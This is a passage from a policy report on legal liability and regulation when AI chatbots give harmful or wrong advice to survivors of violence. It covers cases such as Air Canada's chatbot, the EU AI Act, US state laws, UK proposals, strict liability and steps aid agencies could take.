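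A loss of staff should also lead to a shutdown. Heller, who led Signpost, recalls that cuts to foreign aid in 2025 put its funding at risk, and that the IRC merged its technical team with another. A chatbot costs little to leave running after its supervisors have lost their jobs. If a service promised survivors that a counsellor could take over, it should switch the chatbot off or limit it to checked text during any hours when it can no longer pay for a counsellor.

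## Who answers when a chatbot harms a survivor

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after the journey. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal held the airline liable even though the chatbot had linked to the page with the correct rule.

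A survivor who loses compensation because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline has been harmed by much the same kind of error as Moffatt was. But few survivors in a war have any of the advantages he had: a screenshot, a low-cost tribunal for small claims, and an opponent that had both run the chatbot and sold him the ticket.

### Who could be responsible

Up to four parties are involved when a chatbot answers a survivor. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model. A second firm may adapt it with instructions, documents and filters. A charity or aid agency offers the chatbot to survivors, and a funder pays for it. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Aimee Says, for example, adapts GPT and offers the result to the public.

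Suppose a chatbot gives a survivor the wrong deadline for starting drugs to prevent HIV. The model may have failed to use the correct passage, or the firm's search system may have retrieved the wrong one. The charity may have left an old protocol among the documents the chatbot searches, perhaps because the funder stopped paying for updates after the first year. The survivor sees the same wrong answer in each case and cannot tell whose mistake it was.

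Spencer and Masboungi think it may be unrealistic to hold developers accountable, because other firms change the models in ways the developers don't control. They place responsibility mainly with the agencies that deploy chatbots. This is a sensible starting point, since these agencies decide to offer the chatbots and can switch them off. But developers should also be responsible for faults their models had before anyone adapted them.

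In the US, a mother sued Google and the companion app Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the companies were liable.

Developers also use their own rules to pass responsibility to customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from providing tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. If a charity's GPT-based chatbot advises survivors on their cases without a lawyer's involvement, the charity may be breaking OpenAI's terms, which would weaken any claim it later made against the company.

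### What the terms of service leave to the user

Spencer and Masboungi reprint parts of the terms that five mental health chatbots had in March and April 2025.

| Chatbot | What the provider disclaims | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatCare | Any guarantee that the information is accurate, reliable or complete | Finding an expert for medical, legal or financial advice |
| Elomia and Woebot | Liability for errors, omissions and any resulting loss | "Full responsibility" for how she uses the information |
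| Limbic | Any medical or other advice, and any promised benefit | Using it at her own discretion, with a clinician's guidance |
| Wysa | Medical or clinical advice, and suitability for a crisis | Consulting a qualified person before she acts on anything |

Only Elomia and Woebot, which use the same wording, expressly release themselves from liability. The other providers protect themselves by promising very little. For example, Wysa is meant to suggest things to do, but its terms include the sentence "No action should be taken based upon any Information contained in the Service".

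Limbic's British terms also cover people who use the software without a clinician, for example while on a waiting list. These users agree that they are not under the care of the health service or Limbic. Under these terms, nobody would be responsible for the care of a survivor waiting for therapy, which is when she is most likely to rely on the software.

Courts don't always enforce such terms. In Britain, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, even if its customers agreed to the terms. If careless advice led to an attack on a survivor, she might still have a claim. But someone who reads that she has released the company from all liability may never ask a lawyer whether this is true.

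### Why a survivor in a war has little practical remedy

The woman from Donetsk in the earlier example doesn't apply for Ukraine's €3,000 payment because a chatbot gave her another scheme's cut-off date. To recover the money in court, she would have to show what the chatbot wrote, although she may have deleted the conversation for her safety and the service may have kept no copy. She would also have to show that the commission would have accepted her, which could mean describing the rape to a judge. She would usually need evidence that the provider had been careless too, most of which would be in the provider's own files. Even with a 50% chance of winning the full €3,000, suing would make financial sense only if it cost her less than €1,500.

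The provider may be in another country, or may have closed. Woebot, for example, shut its app in June 2025. If a UN agency runs the chatbot, the UN's immunity protects it from claims in national courts unless the UN waives it. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued the UN in New York. A US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016, even though the UN had given the victims no other way to bring their claims.

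Aid agencies already have far more power than the people they help, who can rarely hold them accountable for mistakes. Spencer and Masboungi warn that chatbots will widen this gap if agencies don't take responsibility for the chatbots' errors.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that these transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. They apply whatever the system's level of risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The user must be told by the first interaction, but the Act doesn't require the provider to check that she has understood.

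The Act also bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The list doesn't include having survived violence, though a survivor living in extreme poverty could qualify. An app that used a survivor's poverty and isolation to keep her away from other help might break this rule. An app that accidentally gave her a wrong deadline probably wouldn't, because it wouldn't be exploiting her vulnerability.

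In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans start in December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

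| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on exploiting vulnerability |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as justice |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

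A chatbot that only informs survivors of their rights is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list for the justice system covers AI that courts use, or that others use on their behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. A charity that explains a reparation law to a survivor isn't acting for a court.

The high-risk list could cover some related tools. It includes systems that help the police assess whether someone is likely to become a victim of crime, which could cover a danger assessment for partner violence. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, though it is less clear whether reparation counts as one. Systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice, are also listed. OlimpIA, which has handled cases in Spain, analyses users' voices for their emotional state and could be high-risk for that reason,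 even if its legal answers don't make it so.

A charity can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a caseworker. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that human involvement has no effect on the classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines. Some systems that only do preparatory work are exempt from the category. The Commission's examples include supplying references to regulations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission should adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

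The classification matters because providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. The AI Act imposes no such duty on the provider of an ordinary rights chatbot, even if a survivor is hospitalised because of one of its answers. The EU will therefore regulate AI that helps a judge more strictly than AI that tells a survivor she has no case.

The Act also does little for survivors outside the EU. It covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The duty to tell users that a chatbot is a machine may therefore not apply to one that an agency offers only in Sudan.

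### What US states require

In the United States, most of the specific rules come from the states. An Illinois Act of August 2025 in effect makes the staff-only view law for therapy. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions independently. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts peer support and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, so a chatbot that comforts a survivor and refers her to an advocate may be lawful if its makers don't present it as therapy.

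Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also bars suppliers from selling or sharing what identifiable users write, with limited exceptions. This privacy rule may be more valuable to a survivor than the disclosure rule.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That definition might cover a tool such as Aimee, but it wouldn't cover a menu of shelters. A survivor couldn't use this law to sue just because a chatbot gave the wrong legal deadline, since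 an incorrect answer doesn't in itself violate it.

Older state laws are the main restriction on legal answers. They forbid anyone without a licence from practising law, which generally includes giving legal advice. Texas exempts software if it clearly and conspicuously warns users that it is no substitute for a lawyer. A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if users were told that they were talking to a machine. The bill was still before the state senate in early 2026.

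These licensing rules can also stop careful people from helping. Upsolve, a non-profit in New York, wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to give free advice to people sued by debt collectors. It won a court order in 2022 that protected the volunteers from prosecution, but an appeals court set the order aside in 2025. A charity that wants trained volunteers to check a chatbot's legal answers could face the same obstacle.

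Regulators can act against exaggerated claims without deciding what counts as practising law. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and in 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. This approach would work against a company that called its chatbot a lawyer for survivors, but it would be less useful if the company made no promises about a chatbot that often gave wrong answers.

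### The British proposals

*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed British proposals. It is mainly about chatbots that harass women, help stalkers or act out rape with users, and it contains little on bad advice for survivors. But many of the legal gaps it describes affect both problems. The Online Safety Act covers search services and services on which users share content with one another, so it may not cover a chatbot that only talks to its user. Ofcom, the regulator, doesn't investigate individual complaints about online safety. British law on defective products doesn't extend to software.

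Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, is reportedly dealing with more requests for support, partly because chatbots send people to its services, often by mistake. Even when a wrong referral does the survivor no lasting harm, charity staff have to spend time correcting it.

McGlynn and colleagues propose a new AI Safety Act that would require companies to assess risks to women and girls, publish the results of safety tests and withdraw a dangerous service until they fix it. Users could report incidents, and the public could see anonymised data about those incidents. People harmed by a chatbot would have a clear right to sue. A new Online Safety Commission would handle individual complaints and could order compensation, which would suit survivors who can't afford a court case.

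The most controversial proposal is a criminal offence of dangerous deployment. A chatbot would count as dangerous if, among other things, its content posed a substantial risk of causing or contributing to serious physical or psychological harm to users. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended harm. The provider could defend itself with evidence that it had taken all reasonable steps, and prosecutors would then have to disprove this beyond reasonable doubt.

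McGlynn and colleagues designed the offence with careless technology companies in mind, but it could also apply to a charity whose chatbot tells women to reset their phones without warning them that an abuser may react violently. The charity's guilt would depend on what was reasonable for an organisation of its size. If the standard were weeks of testing by a specialist firm, few small charities could afford it.

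The government's plans at the time were much narrower. According to McGlynn and colleagues, its proposed changes to the Online Safety Act concentrated on illegal content. In March 2026 Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, tabled an amendment that would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces illegal content or content harmful to children. Neither would help an adult survivor who missed a deadline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date, since publishing a wrong date isn't illegal. The Law Commission's review of product liability, which began in 2025, could matter more to her if it leads Parliament to extend that liability to software.

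### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a provider pays for the harm its chatbot causes even if it was careful. This would help survivors because they wouldn't have to show what the provider did wrong. McGlynn and colleagues point out that the inner workings of AI systems make such fault very hard to prove. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a milder rule, under which courts would in some cases have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

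The EU is nevertheless about to apply strict liability to software. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, and companies can't use their terms of service to exclude liability. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the woman from Donetsk couldn't use it to recover her €3,000.

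The EU's new product liability directive may not cover wrong advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court decided under the previous directive that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive treats software as a product but still excludes information as such. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as software or as information.

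Opponents of strict liability fear that careful charities would close their chatbots while survivors went on using ChatGPT. Woebot's closure is some evidence that legal burdens can shut down a chatbot. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements. Those were requirements for medical devices, not a form of liability, but a small charity might react to a large legal risk in the same way.

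The invented service from the comparison of oversight methods shows how large that risk could be. It has 52,000 conversations a year, 1 per cent of which contain a harmful error. Suppose 1 per cent of those errors lead to an injury, and the average award is €20,000:

52,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × €20,000 = €104,000 a year

That is only €2 per conversation, but it could exceed a small charity's entire chatbot budget. It is also much less than the €360,000 needed to fill the nine posts, at €40,000 each, for staff to review every answer before it is sent. A provider that only wanted to save money would pay the compensation and leave the answers unchecked. Strict liability could therefore drive out a small charity without persuading a rich company to hire reviewers.

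The objection is weaker if the law also covers general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI could spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users and would have a reason to fix its chatbot's most dangerous answers. The objection is most convincing against laws like Illinois's, which depend on what a provider claims to offer. These laws prohibit a company from advertising a chatbot for therapy even if it has tested the chatbot for that use, but they may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that people use as a therapist.

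Lawmakers could make companies that sell AI services strictly liable and require charities only to take reasonable care. The new EU directive may come close to this, because it covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a charity's free chatbot. But a survivor's right to compensation would then depend on whose chatbot she used. To address this, governments or large funders could pay for a fund that compensates survivors without proof of fault.

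### What aid agencies and funders could require now

Aid agencies don't have to wait for any of these laws. Under the Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary standard that many of them follow, people should be able to report concerns and complaints safely and get them addressed. Funders could make their grants conditional on applying this to chatbots. A survivor should be able to complain by phone, through a health worker or in the chat, without giving her name. If the agency keeps no logs, it can put her question to the same version of the chatbot repeatedly. An error that appears in a fifth of answers would almost certainly show up in 20 attempts:

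1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

This works only if the agency knows which version she used and can still run it. Agencies could require suppliers to announce every change of model and keep the old version available for a few months. Such contracts could follow the amended AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information, technical access and other help those providers need. An agency could ask for the same terms for a chatbot that isn't high-risk, and add a clause on who pays when an error harms someone.

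Agencies could also share reports of incidents. Many chatbots rely on the same few models, so an agency in Kenya that finds its chatbot giving the wrong deadline for starting HIV prevention drugs could warn an agency in South Sudan. A report would need to include the model, the language, the type of question, the error and the correction, but nothing about the survivor. Agencies will hesitate to report errors if they expect to lose their grants, so funders would have to penalise concealment more heavily than errors. Agencies could adapt the draft EU guidance on reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI, listed by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

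Spencer and Masboungi recommend that agencies adopt a risk management framework, and suggest drawing on those from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization. They also want clear terms on accuracy, liability and the limits of use. An agency could start by replacing its disclaimer with a short statement of what it will do if the chatbot is wrong.

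A survivor may need practical help more than money. If the woman from Donetsk complains while the state commission is still taking applications, a caseworker can spend a few hours helping her apply, and she may get the full €3,000. If she complains after applications have closed, the agency can ask the commission to accept a late one and confirm the chatbot's error in writing.
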